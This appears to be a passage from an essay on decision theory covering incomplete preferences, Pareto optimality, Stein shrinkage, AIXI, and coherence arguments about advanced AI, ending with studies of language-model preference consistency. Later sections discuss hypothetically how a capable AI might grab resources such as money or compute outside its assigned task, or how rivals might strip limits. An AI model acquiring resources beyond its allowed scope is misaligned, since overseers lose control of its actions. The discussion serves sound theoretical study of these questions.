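Hare leans towards a theory called *prospectism*, which considers every consistent way of filling the gaps in your preferences. You may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Suppose we fill the gaps by setting A at 10, B at 0 and the dollar at 1. The right box is then worth (11 + 1)/2 = 6 and the left box (0 + 10)/2 = 5. If A is 0 and B is 10, the figures are the same. The right box has the higher expected utility however we fill the gaps, so prospectism requires you to take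 it.

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call *Competitiveness*, under which you may choose any option whose outcome is not worse than the alternatives in any state of the world. The left box meets this condition, so you may take it.

Both verdicts are consistent with avoiding dominated options, but they compare the options on different coordinates. For Bales and colleagues, the coordinates are the states of the world, and each entry is the prize you would get in that state. The right box does not dominate the left, because A+ is not at least as good as B and B+ is not at least as good as A. For Hare, the coordinates are the ways of filling the gaps, and each entry is an expected utility. The right box dominates the left because it scores 6 to the left box's 5 on both coordinates above.

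Hare also argues more simply that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that there is no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with an example in which a charity flips a coin to decide what goes in each box. If it lands heads, the charity puts a voucher for casual clothes in the left box, a voucher for suits in the right, and a suit in each. If it lands tails, it swaps the vouchers and leaves out the suits. Either way, it adds a dollar to the right box. Item by item, both boxes offer the same chances of everything except the dollar. But suppose you would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything that includes the suit voucher. Only the left box can give you that combination, so it seems you should take it. The example is a good reason not to count items separately, but it does not affect prospectism, which compares whole outcomes.

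Bales and colleagues object to prospectism itself with a case in which A goes in the right-hand box only if a die lands on six. Prospectism then lets you take either box, although the dollar is still on the right. They find this odd because the original appeal of the right box didn't seem to depend on the exact odds. But the left box now offers a five in six chance of A, and the right box only one in six. Someone who can't compare A with B could reasonably give up a dollar for the higher chance of A.

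The independence axiom also supports choosing the right box. Replacing A with A+ improves an even gamble between A and B, and replacing B with B+ improves it again. The resulting gamble has the same odds as the right box. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) shows that removing completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty leaves the agent with a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. It is then natural to prefer an option that does better under every member of the set.

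As before, a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) beats a sure (4, 4) whatever the weights. An agent that judges gambles this way but ranks sure payoffs only by dominance would therefore prefer the coin to (4, 4), though it prefers neither of the coin's possible results to (4, 4). Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom, *Negative Dominance*, that forbids this. It allows you to prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring Hare's right box satisfies the axiom because A+ is better than A, but preferring the coin violates it. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, they cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence. Complete preferences can satisfy both, and in *Of marbles and matchsticks* Lederman asks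 whether a puzzle about incomplete preferences shows that rationality requires complete ones.

The dispute between Wentworth and Thornley about uncertain offers raises the same questions. Suppose an agent holding A− can swap it for B, and will then have an even chance of being offered A in exchange for B. One of Thornley's critics argued that keeping A− is wasteful. An agent that accepts B can get A, which is better than A−, if the offer comes, and otherwise still has B, which is no worse than A−. Bales and colleagues find a general principle of this kind plausible, namely that an agent should choose an option that is worse in no state and better in some.

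Thornley rejects the principle because it leads in a circle. The following three gambles show how, if the states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | A− | B |
| Y | A− | B | A |
| Z | B | A | A− |

X is better than Y in state 1, Y is better than Z in state 3, and Z is better than X in state 2. In each pair, the first gamble is not worse in any state. An agent that applied the principle to each pair would pay a penny to swap Y for X, another to swap X for Z and a third to swap Z for Y, although all three gambles give the same chance of each prize.

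Without that principle, keeping A− is not a dominated choice, whether the coordinates are states or ways of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. If they are states, accepting B does not dominate keeping A−, because B is not at least as good as A− if the offer fails to come. If they are ways of filling the gaps, accepting B does not dominate either, because keeping A− scores higher if B is worth very little, though accepting B scores higher if B is worth a great deal.

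## How much behaviour does Pareto optimality rule out?

How much Pareto optimality rules out depends on which possible worlds we count. It rules out the most familiar estimate in a standard statistical problem, but it rules out nothing if the worlds include everything a computer could simulate.

### Ten means at once

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate ten unknown means. She has one measurement of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, and she judges an estimate by the sum of its ten squared errors. The obvious estimate of each mean is its measurement. Each measurement has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk (the expected sum) is 10 whatever the means are.

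*Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) lists this estimate's attractions, including that it is the maximum likelihood estimate and the best unbiased one. According to *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012), statisticians firmly conjectured that it was admissible for any number of means. Stein believed this too until two colleagues helped change his mind. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (1956), he proved that the estimate is admissible for one or two means but not for three or more.

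James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, later gave an explicit formula for a better estimate. If *x* is the list of *p* measurements and ‖*x*‖² is the sum of their squares, the James-Stein estimate is

(1 − (*p* − 2)/‖*x*‖²) *x*.

For example, if the squares of ten measurements add up to 20, the statistician multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The risk of this estimate is

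*p* − (*p* − 2)² E[1/(*p* − 2 + 2*K*)],

where *K* is a random whole number with a Poisson distribution, whose mean is half the sum of the squares of the true means. The subtracted term is always positive, so the risk is always below *p*. If all ten means are zero, *K* is always zero and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. The advantage shrinks as the means move away from zero, but it never disappears.

| Value of each of the ten means | Risk of the measurements | Risk of James-Stein |
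|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

The estimate works because random errors tend to make the list of measurements too far from zero overall. On average, they add 10 to the sum of the squared measurements. Stein points out that with many means, the statistician can be practically sure that the list of true means is closer to zero than the list of measurements.

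Suppose she shrinks every measurement by a fixed fraction *a*. If *S* is the sum of the squares of the true means, her risk is 10(1 − *a*)² + *a*²*S*, and the best fraction is 10/(10 + *S*). She should halve every measurement when *S* is 10, which gives a risk of 5. She doesn't know *S*, but *Stein Estimation for Spherically Symmetric Distributions* (2012) notes that ‖*x*‖² has an expected value of 10 + *S*, so she can estimate the best fraction from the data. This gives the James-Stein formula, except with *p* in place of *p* − 2. Estimating the fraction raises her risk from 5 to about 6.2. When the true means are large, ‖*x*‖² is large, and the formula leaves the measurements almost unchanged.

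Shrinking the measurements towards any other list chosen in advance, instead of zero, also dominates reporting them unchanged. Stein observes that with three or more means, every admissible estimate involves an arbitrary choice of this kind. Pareto optimality therefore rules out reporting the measurements unchanged, but it doesn't determine what the statistician should shrink them towards.

### Whose error counts?

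The James-Stein estimate lowers the total error, but it can make the error on a particular mean much worse. Suppose one of 100 means is 10 and the rest are zero. By Stein's rough calculation for many means, the formula roughly halves every measurement. Its squared error on the large mean is then about 25, compared with 1 for the unadjusted measurement. The squared errors on the other 99 means also add up to about 25, instead of 99. The total falls from 100 to about 50, but someone who cares mainly about the large mean would do better with the unadjusted measurements.

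If we treat the error on each mean as a separate criterion, no estimate dominates the measurements. Stein notes that knowing about the other measurements cannot make it easier to estimate a single mean. *Rethinking Mean Square Error* (2024) argues that the whole paradox is an artefact of judging estimates by mean squared error. The paradox does not arise under the measure of information that the paper proposes instead. The paper still accepts that James-Stein has the lower error, and for 14 means that all equal 2.5, it puts that error at 12.53, against 14 for the measurements.

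James and Stein showed that a similar estimate still dominates the measurements under losses that level off for large errors, so the result does not depend, as some early readers feared, on squared error growing without limit. They also stated without proof that the errors need not be normally distributed. The result does depend on the statistician being willing to accept a larger error on one mean in exchange for smaller errors on others.

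The measurements are also a limit of Bayes rules. Suppose the statistician's prior for each mean is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation *K*. Her Bayes rule multiplies every measurement by *K*²/(*K*² + 1), which is about 0.99 when *K* is 10 and 0.9999 when *K* is 100. These rules are all admissible, but as *K* grows they approach the measurements themselves, which are inadmissible. This is a practical case of the dominated limit points found on the tilted cone.

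### Always answering 7

Now consider an estimator that ignores the data and always answers 7. It is admissible.

To dominate the constant answer 7, another estimator would have to do at least as well when the true mean is 7. The constant answer has no error there, so the other estimator would also have to answer 7 with probability one. With normally distributed errors, any range of measurements that is possible under one mean is possible under every other. The other estimator would therefore answer 7 with probability one whatever the mean is, which makes it the same estimator.

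The same argument applies to ten means. Answering 7 for all of them is admissible, even though reporting the measurements is not. If every mean is 107, the constant answer has a risk of 100,000, compared with 10 for the measurements. Hardly anyone would prefer the constant answer, but nothing dominates it, because a rule that is perfect in one possible world can be Pareto optimal however badly it does in the others.

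The constant answer is also the only best choice for someone who is certain the mean is 7, so it is an exposed point.

### Counting undominated options

An option becomes harder to dominate as the number of criteria grows, because another option must score at least as high on every one. Suppose 1,000 options receive independent random scores on each criterion, with no ties, and the agent cannot mix them. With one criterion, only the highest-scoring option is undominated.

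With two criteria, line up the options from best to worst on the first. Only an option that comes earlier in the line can dominate a later one. The option in position *u* is therefore undominated exactly when it has the highest second score among the first *u* options. The scores are independent, so this has a probability of 1/*u*. The expected number of undominated options is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5.

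With three criteria, we can again line up the options from best to worst on the first criterion. The option in position *u* is undominated if no option before it is better on both remaining criteria. By the previous result, *u* options with two criteria include an expected *H*ᵤ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*u* undominated ones. Each of the *u* options is equally likely to be undominated, so the option in position *u* is undominated with probability *H*ᵤ/*u*. Summing this over positions 1 to 1,000 gives an expected total of about 28.8 undominated options.

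Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, state this step as a general rule for adding one more criterion to any number of criteria. Applying the rule repeatedly gives these figures.

| Number of criteria | Expected number undominated, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

With 20 criteria, dominance is rare. One given option dominates another with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. There are 999,000 ordered pairs among 1,000 options, so we should expect about one case of dominance. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, put the threshold number of criteria at about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is 19.9 for 1,000 options. If the number of criteria exceeds this threshold by a growing margin, the probability that any option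 is dominated tends to zero.

Real criteria are seldom independent. Fewer options are undominated when those that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and more are undominated when the criteria conflict. Allowing mixtures also removes some options. Even so, the figures suggest that avoiding dominated options rules out little for an agent with many criteria, and there may be infinitely many criteria when they are possible worlds.

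### Every policy is efficient if the worlds are varied enough

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter studied an agent that knows only that its environment belongs to some finite or countably infinite class. At each step, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It gives each environment in the class a positive weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected rewards.

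Hutter proves that this policy is Pareto optimal by the earlier argument from weights to efficiency, which applies because every weight is positive.

AIXI is an agent of this type whose class contains every computable environment, and it gives more weight to those that a short program can describe. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter proposed it as an ideal of intelligent behaviour, and its Pareto optimality seemed to count in its favour.

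Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that in this class every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose someone claims that policy Q dominates policy P. The two must at some point respond differently to the same history, or they would always earn the same rewards. Leike and Hutter then construct an environment in three steps:

1. It produces the observations and rewards of that shared history, up to the point where P and Q part.
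2. If the agent then takes P's action, it pays a reward of 1 at every step forever.
3. If the agent takes any other action, it pays 0 forever.

P does better than Q in this environment, so Q does not dominate P. The environment is computable even if P is not, because a program for it only has to store a finite history and one action.

For example, suppose P presses the left button at every step, while Q presses left three times and then switches to the right. The hostile environment treats both the same for three steps, then rewards left and punishes right forever. If each step counts half as much as the one before, P finishes ahead by an eighth of the total reward available. One such environment can stop many rivals from dominating P, but not all of them. P is Pareto optimal because the class contains a suitable environment for each rival.

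The original proof covered only deterministic policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to all policies and to any class that contains the computable environments. The result also holds for much smaller classes, because the hostile environments have only finitely many internal states.

Stein's problem has no such hostile worlds. The ten means can take any values, but the errors always follow the same distribution, and the statistician's choice of method does not affect the data. So in no world does she do worse merely because she chose to shrink the measurements. Pareto optimality can rule out a method there only because the problem excludes such worlds.

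### Stronger standards

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal. The table compares it with some stricter standards. The last column shows what happens to each when the class contains every computable environment with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Standard | What the policy must do | What it takes for granted | With all computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
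| Pareto optimality | Have no rival that dominates it | A class of environments | Every policy passes |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Have the highest weighted sum of rewards | A particular set of weights | Any computable policy comes close under some weights |
| Self-optimisation | Approach the best possible average reward in every environment | That some policy can do this | No policy passes |
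| Minimax | Have the best worst case | Payoffs comparable across environments | Every policy ties |
| Minimax regret | Have the smallest worst-case shortfall | Payoffs comparable across environments | All policies that do not randomise tie |

Balanced Pareto optimality weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. Hutter shows that if an agent switches away from the policy with the highest weighted sum, its weighted losses are at least as large as its weighted gains. For instance, if it loses 0.05 in an environment with weight 0.01 and loses nothing elsewhere, it can gain at most 0.5 in an environment with weight 0.001.

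Fixing the weights rules out a great deal of behaviour, but Leike and Hutter show how much depends on which weights are chosen. AIXI's weights depend on program length, and therefore on the programming language. For any computable policy, they find a language that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure. Unless the agent expects almost no reward from the policy, it never departs, and so never discovers that the threatened loss of reward isn't real.

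Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones, and its prior favours a policy that gets every third digit right. It will be right a third of the time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. The agent is still doing as well as it can by the standard of its own weights.

Self-optimisation does not require choosing weights. It requires the agent's average reward in every environment of the class to approach what an agent that knew the environment would earn. Hutter proves that if any policy achieves this for a given class, the policy with the highest weighted sum does too, whatever the positive weights. Self-optimising policies exist for environments with finitely many states in which some policy keeps returning to every state, because the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

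No policy can do well in every environment if mistakes can be permanent. For example, pressing left on the first step might lead to a reward of 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in another, while pressing right does the reverse.

One response is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. A weaker version of this standard requires the gap to shrink to zero on average over time. An agent that explores enough can meet it in every computable environment, but AIXI does not explore enough. Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap. Once the agent is stuck somewhere with low rewards and little to learn, it soon does as well as any agent could there. Meeting the standard may also require the agent to explore actions that it expects to be disastrous.

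Minimax and minimax regret do not use weights either. Regret in a world is the gap between the agent's payoff and the best payoff available there. Suppose an agent must choose between (10, 1) and (2, 2). Minimax selects (2, 2), because its worst payoff is 2, while the worst payoff of (10, 1) is 1. Minimax regret selects (10, 1), because its largest regret is 1, while (2, 2) has a regret of 8 in the first world.

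If we measure payoffs in the second world in units a tenth of the size, the options become (10, 10) and (2, 20), and both verdicts reverse. Pareto optimality does not depend on the units, which is part of the reason it rules out so little.

In Stein's problem, minimax and admissibility rule out different estimators. Using the measurements themselves as estimates is minimax, because no estimator can guarantee a risk below 10, but James-Stein dominates it. James-Stein is also minimax, because its risk never exceeds 10. The estimator that always answers 7 is admissible, but its risk is unbounded. Minimax regret gives the same results as minimax risk, because for any list of means some constant estimator has zero risk, so regret equals risk.

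Across all computable environments, neither worst-case reward nor worst-case regret distinguishes one deterministic policy from another. One environment gives a reward of 0 forever whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst-case reward. For any deterministic policy, another environment gives 0 forever after that policy's first action and 1 forever after any other first action, so every deterministic policy has the largest possible worst-case regret.

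### Does any behaviour maximise some utility function?

Critics also say it is trivial to claim that an agent maximises utility. For any policy, however foolish, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to every other history. The policy then maximises expected utility. This resembles Leike and Hutter's construction, except that the reward for following the policy is in the utility function instead of the environment. A utility function that gives every history the same value also works, because every policy is then optimal.

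The usual reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose someone chooses between each pair of three pizza toppings and is never indifferent. There are eight possible choice patterns. If utility depends only on the topping, only six are possible, one for each ranking of the toppings. The other two are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If utility can also depend on which pair was offered, all eight are possible.

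The restriction rules out a larger share of behaviour when there are more options. Ten toppings make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns of choice, but about 3.6 million rankings. A utility function over toppings therefore rules out all but about one pattern in 9.7 million.

This reply succeeds, but the restriction needs a justification. Someone who pays pennies to trade pizzas in a circle may enjoy trading, like the traveller who moves between cities for the sake of the trip. The agent that refused both the pepper and the mushroom offers doesn't maximise any utility function that depends only on its final holdings and rises with each, but it may maximise one that includes a dislike of trading. To say that these agents are making a mistake, we need to know what they care about, and a theorem about dominated options doesn't provide that information.

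Restricting utility is also not enough if the agent's beliefs are unrestricted. AIXI's utility is a fixed function of its rewards, but Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, then for any policy, some set of positive weights on the computable environments makes following it the only optimal course. The pizza example avoids this problem because the person knows which topping each choice will bring. When an agent is uncertain what its actions lead to, saying that it maximises utility rules out behaviour only if we limit both what it can want and what it can believe.

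## What can an observer conclude from an agent's efficiency?

Whether an agent's choice is Pareto optimal depends on its options and criteria, not on who is observing. But an observer often doesn't know all the options, especially if the agent is better at finding them. Yudkowsky addressed this by defining efficiency relative to an observer. The article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* on Arbital, a reference website he helped found, calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a mistake there that you can systematically predict.

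### Mistakes the observer cannot predict

An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. Even a superhuman AI would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But we shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too high, because it could follow the same reasoning that led us to expect this and correct the estimate.

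Share prices are the most familiar example. The market can badly misjudge a large company, and the price may later fall sharply. Yet anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 per cent moves in such prices a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken. One reader of the article described feeling during a trading game that the market might well be wrong, and a bet might even pay off, but that betting at all would lose money on average.

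An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to an observer if its strategy serves its own goal at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of in that domain. Suppose someone predicts that an AI built to make paperclips will follow a plan that yields 1,000 of them, and we can think of a plan that yields 2,000. If the AI is efficient relative to us, we can conclude that it won't use the first plan, unless we have misjudged one of the two. It may not use our plan either, because it may have a better one.

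Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares two generations of chess engines. A strong amateur might beat an engine from 1985 and notice that it moves its queen too often. An amateur without a computer could not find such quirks in an engine from 2015. If that engine makes a move that looks bad to her, she should conclude that the move is better than she thought, or that the one she preferred is worse.

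The engine can be efficient relative to the amateur without playing perfectly, and a stronger engine may beat it. Arbital makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think, so the same engine can be efficient relative to one person and not another. The amateur can predict that the engine will beat her but not every move it will make, because if she could predict every move, she could play as well as it does.

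Neither instrumental efficiency nor Pareto optimality implies the other. If an engine accepts a draw because it missed a win that no human can see either, it has chosen a dominated option, but no human could have named a better one. The statistician's rule of always answering 7 is Pareto optimal, but anyone who sees a measurement of 107 can suggest a better answer.

A company can lack instrumental efficiency even if its share price is epistemically efficient. Investors may know for years that a chief executive is bad for the business. They can't profit from knowing this because the share price already reflects it, and the price rises only when the board fires him. Arbital concludes that corporations are not superintelligences, since outsiders can often name something a company should do differently.

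A commenter on the article doubted that the notion of efficiency is very useful, because few arguments about AI depend on a system being at least as good as humans in every way, and the dangers don't suddenly change at that point. Someone replied that the notion is useful for quickly answering anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will overlook an obvious strategy. Another commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything, arguing that it would correct any bias it knew of and would predict its own errors better than humans could. But assuming that it would predict its own errors better than humans could is close to assuming that it is efficient.

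### From hidden mistakes to apparent coherence

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent is coherent if its choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. The article argues that incoherent agents waste resources, and that strong enough optimisation removes any waste that is easy to detect. If humans can predict a particular kind of waste, it must be easy to detect. We should therefore be unable to predict any specific, large incoherence in a highly optimised agent.

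The article illustrates the waste with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function over money fits both preferences, because each gamble in the second pair is a 10 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

Suppose the gamble goes ahead only if a ten-sided die lands on 9, and a switch determines whether the player then gets the sure million or the 90 per cent chance of five million. The switch starts at the sure million. Before the roll, she pays a penny to move it. If the die lands on 9, she pays another penny to move it back, which leaves her two cents worse off than if she had left the switch alone. If it lands on any other number, she is one cent worse off.

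She can notice the missing pennies and change her habits without knowing any decision theory. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) lists three ways such losses could shape an AI system. The system may have an incentive to reform its own preferences. Whatever produces the system, such as a designer or a selection process, may have an incentive to make it more coherent. Coherent systems may also have an advantage when competing with incoherent ones.

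But removing the waste doesn't always produce a utility function. The player could keep her unusual preferences and stick to her plan, as Garrabrant's couple do, by leaving the switch alone after the roll. She would then violate the independence axiom without any sure loss. An agent with preferential gaps can also avoid sure losses. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also finds that the argument from competence to expected utility maximisation fails, although he thinks its failure points to subtler and more plausible arguments. We can expect a highly optimised agent's waste to be hard to find, which is a weaker claim than that the agent has a utility function.

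Arbital also accepts that no agent with limited computing power can be perfectly coherent. Such an agent might give a mathematical claim a 60 per cent chance of being true, then give 70 per cent to the claim and a helpful lemma both being true, because the lemma suggests how a proof could go. That is incoherent, since two claims can't be more probable together than one of them alone. The prediction therefore covers only incoherence large enough to be worth removing. Harmless inconsistencies could survive, and humans might be able to predict them.

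The prediction depends on three premises: the agent has been optimised enough, the observer knows its goal, and the optimisation covered the domain where the observer is watching it.

### How much optimisation is enough?

Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to expect powerful agents to be highly optimised, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building very capable agents tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and an agent that became very capable without it would probably optimise itself. Both reasons fail if someone gets a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous computing power, then stops it from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky gave the claim a probability of 75 per cent.

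How strong a process of optimisation has been is a separate question, and Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

bits of optimisation = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

The best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes, which is worth 2 bits because two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least as good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

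The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. If a single switch determines whether the world survives, and both settings are equally likely, setting it correctly counts as only 1 bit.

It also needs a baseline, a probability distribution over what would have happened without the agent. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes would have occurred half the time anyway, achieving it is worth 1 bit instead of 10. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests comparing the agent with a reference agent, which might do nothing. People often use their own baseline without noticing. As *Measuring Optimization Power* points out, a solution that seems obvious to a human looks unimpressive when a machine finds it, even if a chimpanzee could never find it.

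A high score for optimisation power doesn't necessarily indicate skill. A program that tries 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically score 10 or 11 bits. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores the number of attempts, and another asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely things. So no number of bits guarantees that an agent has stopped making mistakes we could find.

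If an agent has several criteria, the measure is undefined without a ranking of the outcomes. *Order-theoretic optimization* requires an ordering in which, of any two different outcomes, one is greater. Dominance can leave two outcomes unranked. Weighting the criteria ranks them unless they tie, but the number of bits then depends on the weights. The table treats the four options from the first section as equally likely.

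| Option | Bits with equal weights | Bits with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| B = (0, 10) | 1 | 0 |
| C = (4, 4) | 0.4 | 1 |
| E = (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |

B ties for first place under equal weights and for last place under the others. We could avoid weights by counting only the achieved option and the options that dominate it. But with 20 independent criteria and 1,000 options, hardly any option is dominated, so an agent would get nearly the maximum score, about 10 bits, for almost any choice.

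### Does the observer know the goal?

A chess engine programmed to lose will give away its queen at the first opportunity, and an observer who thinks it is trying to win will see one blunder after another.

*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests inferring the goal from some of the agent's behaviour and using it to predict the rest. Supposing that a system has a goal is worthwhile only if describing the goal takes less information than the goal lets us predict. For example, if 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, we gain nothing by supposing that a mind wanted exactly that string. Producing it on purpose would have taken 30 bits of optimisation, but describing it also takes 30 bits.

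This is one answer to the complaint that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace offers another, which is that finding a utility function to fit some behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is coherent. According to AI Impacts, coherence concerns how an agent's behaviour fits with its preferences, so an observer would have to know something about those preferences. Coherence arguments can also make some behaviour much less likely without ruling any out completely.

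The goal of many real systems is unclear. One reader of Arbital's article tried to apply it to Google Maps and couldn't find a definition of the program's goal under which humans couldn't improve on its routes. When a route looked stupid, the reader thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that it really was stupid.

### Strength in one domain

A chess engine can play better than any human while ignoring everything except the board. It chooses only among legal moves, so it never insults its opponent or hacks into the tournament's computer, even if doing so would win more games. Critics of the argument that competent AI will be dangerous take this as proof that a system can be very strong in one domain and pass up available gains everywhere else. An observer who watches the engine win a thousand games learns nothing about how it would behave outside chess.

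An engine like this is narrow because its options are narrow. A narrow goal doesn't guarantee that a system with broad options will leave the rest of the world alone. For example, a coding agent that cares only about the quality of its code could still have a use for money, which could buy computing power that might improve the code.

The critics reply that utility can depend on an agent's actions as well as their results. For example, one trading program might maximise profit, while a second gets a utility of 1 if it copies the first whenever the first would trade legally and makes no trade whenever the first would break the law, and 0 otherwise. The second program maximises its utility, never breaks the law, and may make almost as much money as the first. An observer who assumed that its utility was profit could name better strategies for it, but those strategies would not increase its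 actual utility.

Training such a program may be harder, because a company knows its profit every day but courts can take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The critics suggest first training a program to maximise profit and then training a second one to imitate it within limits, which might roughly double the cost. They expect companies to accept such costs, because an employer who wouldn't trust a human subordinate to break rules for the greater good has little reason to trust a program to. They admit that these reasons weaken as AI systems approach superhuman ability and people give them broader tasks.

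Defenders of the coherence argument answer that general competence tends to close these gaps, because a system that works across many domains will often meet resources it has been ignoring. If using them would help it succeed, training that rewards success will teach it to use them. A rival company may also remove limits that its competitors keep. *The Problem*, an essay on the future of AI, predicts that weak AIs will combine "subhuman and superhuman skills in different domains" and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

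That forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, but a system may have no reason to do everything it can. The pressure to close a gap exists only where closing it helps with whatever the system is rewarded for. A chess engine that could pick up a dollar on the way to its next game would not play better chess by doing so, so nothing in its training would push it to start. We should therefore expect gaps to close unevenly, starting with those that make the system less successful by its own measure.

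### How consistent are current AI models?

Researchers have begun to test whether the choices of language models fit a single utility function. Even the wording of a question can distort the results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models have stable preferences instead of assuming that they do. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options should choose each label half the time, but it will not if it favours whichever comes first.

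*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This model gives each outcome an average score, adds random noise, and predicts that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher total. Larger language models expressed more decisive preferences with fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

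*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models, with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. It fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the others. Accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent across the 28 combinations of model and subject, and was never below 88.9 per cent. Model size made little difference. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 93.6 per cent, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4 per cent.

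*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test, *strong stochastic transitivity*, and gets a different result. If a model chooses L over M at least half the time, and M over N at least half the time, it should choose L over N at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Any single set of scores with independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition. In every model and dataset, the paper found significantly more violations than could arise by chance under any such scores, so a single ranking with noise could not explain them.

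The two results are compatible. Suppose a model follows the ranking L, M, N 60 per cent of the time, M, N, L 20 per cent of the time and N, L, M 20 per cent of the time. It then chooses L over M 80 per cent of the time and M over N 80 per cent of the time, but L over N only 60 per cent of the time, which violates the condition. The model behaves more like a group whose members take turns deciding than like an agent with one utility function. Yet the single ranking L, M, N correctly predicts its more frequent choice in every pair. *Utility Engineering* measured accuracy by reducing each pair to its more likely choice, so this model would have received a perfect score on its test.

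*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests models that judge offers for a person based on the person's description of their preferences. Each model puts a dollar value on each item and also compares pairs of offers. If it values a lamp at $40 and a chair at $60, it should rate a lamp for $10 and a chair for $30 as equally good. The paper finds that the models' answers do not fit one set of dollar values. Passing the test would have shown only that the answers agreed with each other, not that the values were right for the person.

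These results are evidence against treating current models' stated preferences as coherent, but weaker evidence about how optimisation affects agents. A model usually loses nothing by answering hypothetical questions inconsistently, so these inconsistencies may be the harmless kind that, according to Arbital, is likely to survive. Consistent answers may not reveal much about behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also tested whether the rankings it had accurately fitted would motivate the models, and reports a gap between the utilities and what the models did.

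## Where does stronger optimisation push an agent?

If a feasible set has flat sides, an agent that maximises a weighted sum almost always ends up at a corner. A small change in the weights may then leave its choice unchanged or move it to a different corner. This matters when an agent optimises hard for weights that its designer got slightly wrong.

### Corners and jumps

A polytope is the set of all mixtures of finitely many points. Suppose an agent can choose (0, 6), (5, 4), (6, 0) or any mixture of them, and puts weight *w* on the first criterion and 1 − *w* on the second.

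| Weight on the first criterion | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | (0, 6) |
| Between 2/7 and 4/5 | (5, 4) |
| Above 4/5 | (6, 0) |

When the weight is exactly 2/7 or 4/5, all points on the edge between two corners tie. At any other weight, a single corner is optimal, and it is an exposed point. With more criteria, a tie still requires the weights to satisfy an exact equation, so for almost all weights only one corner is optimal.

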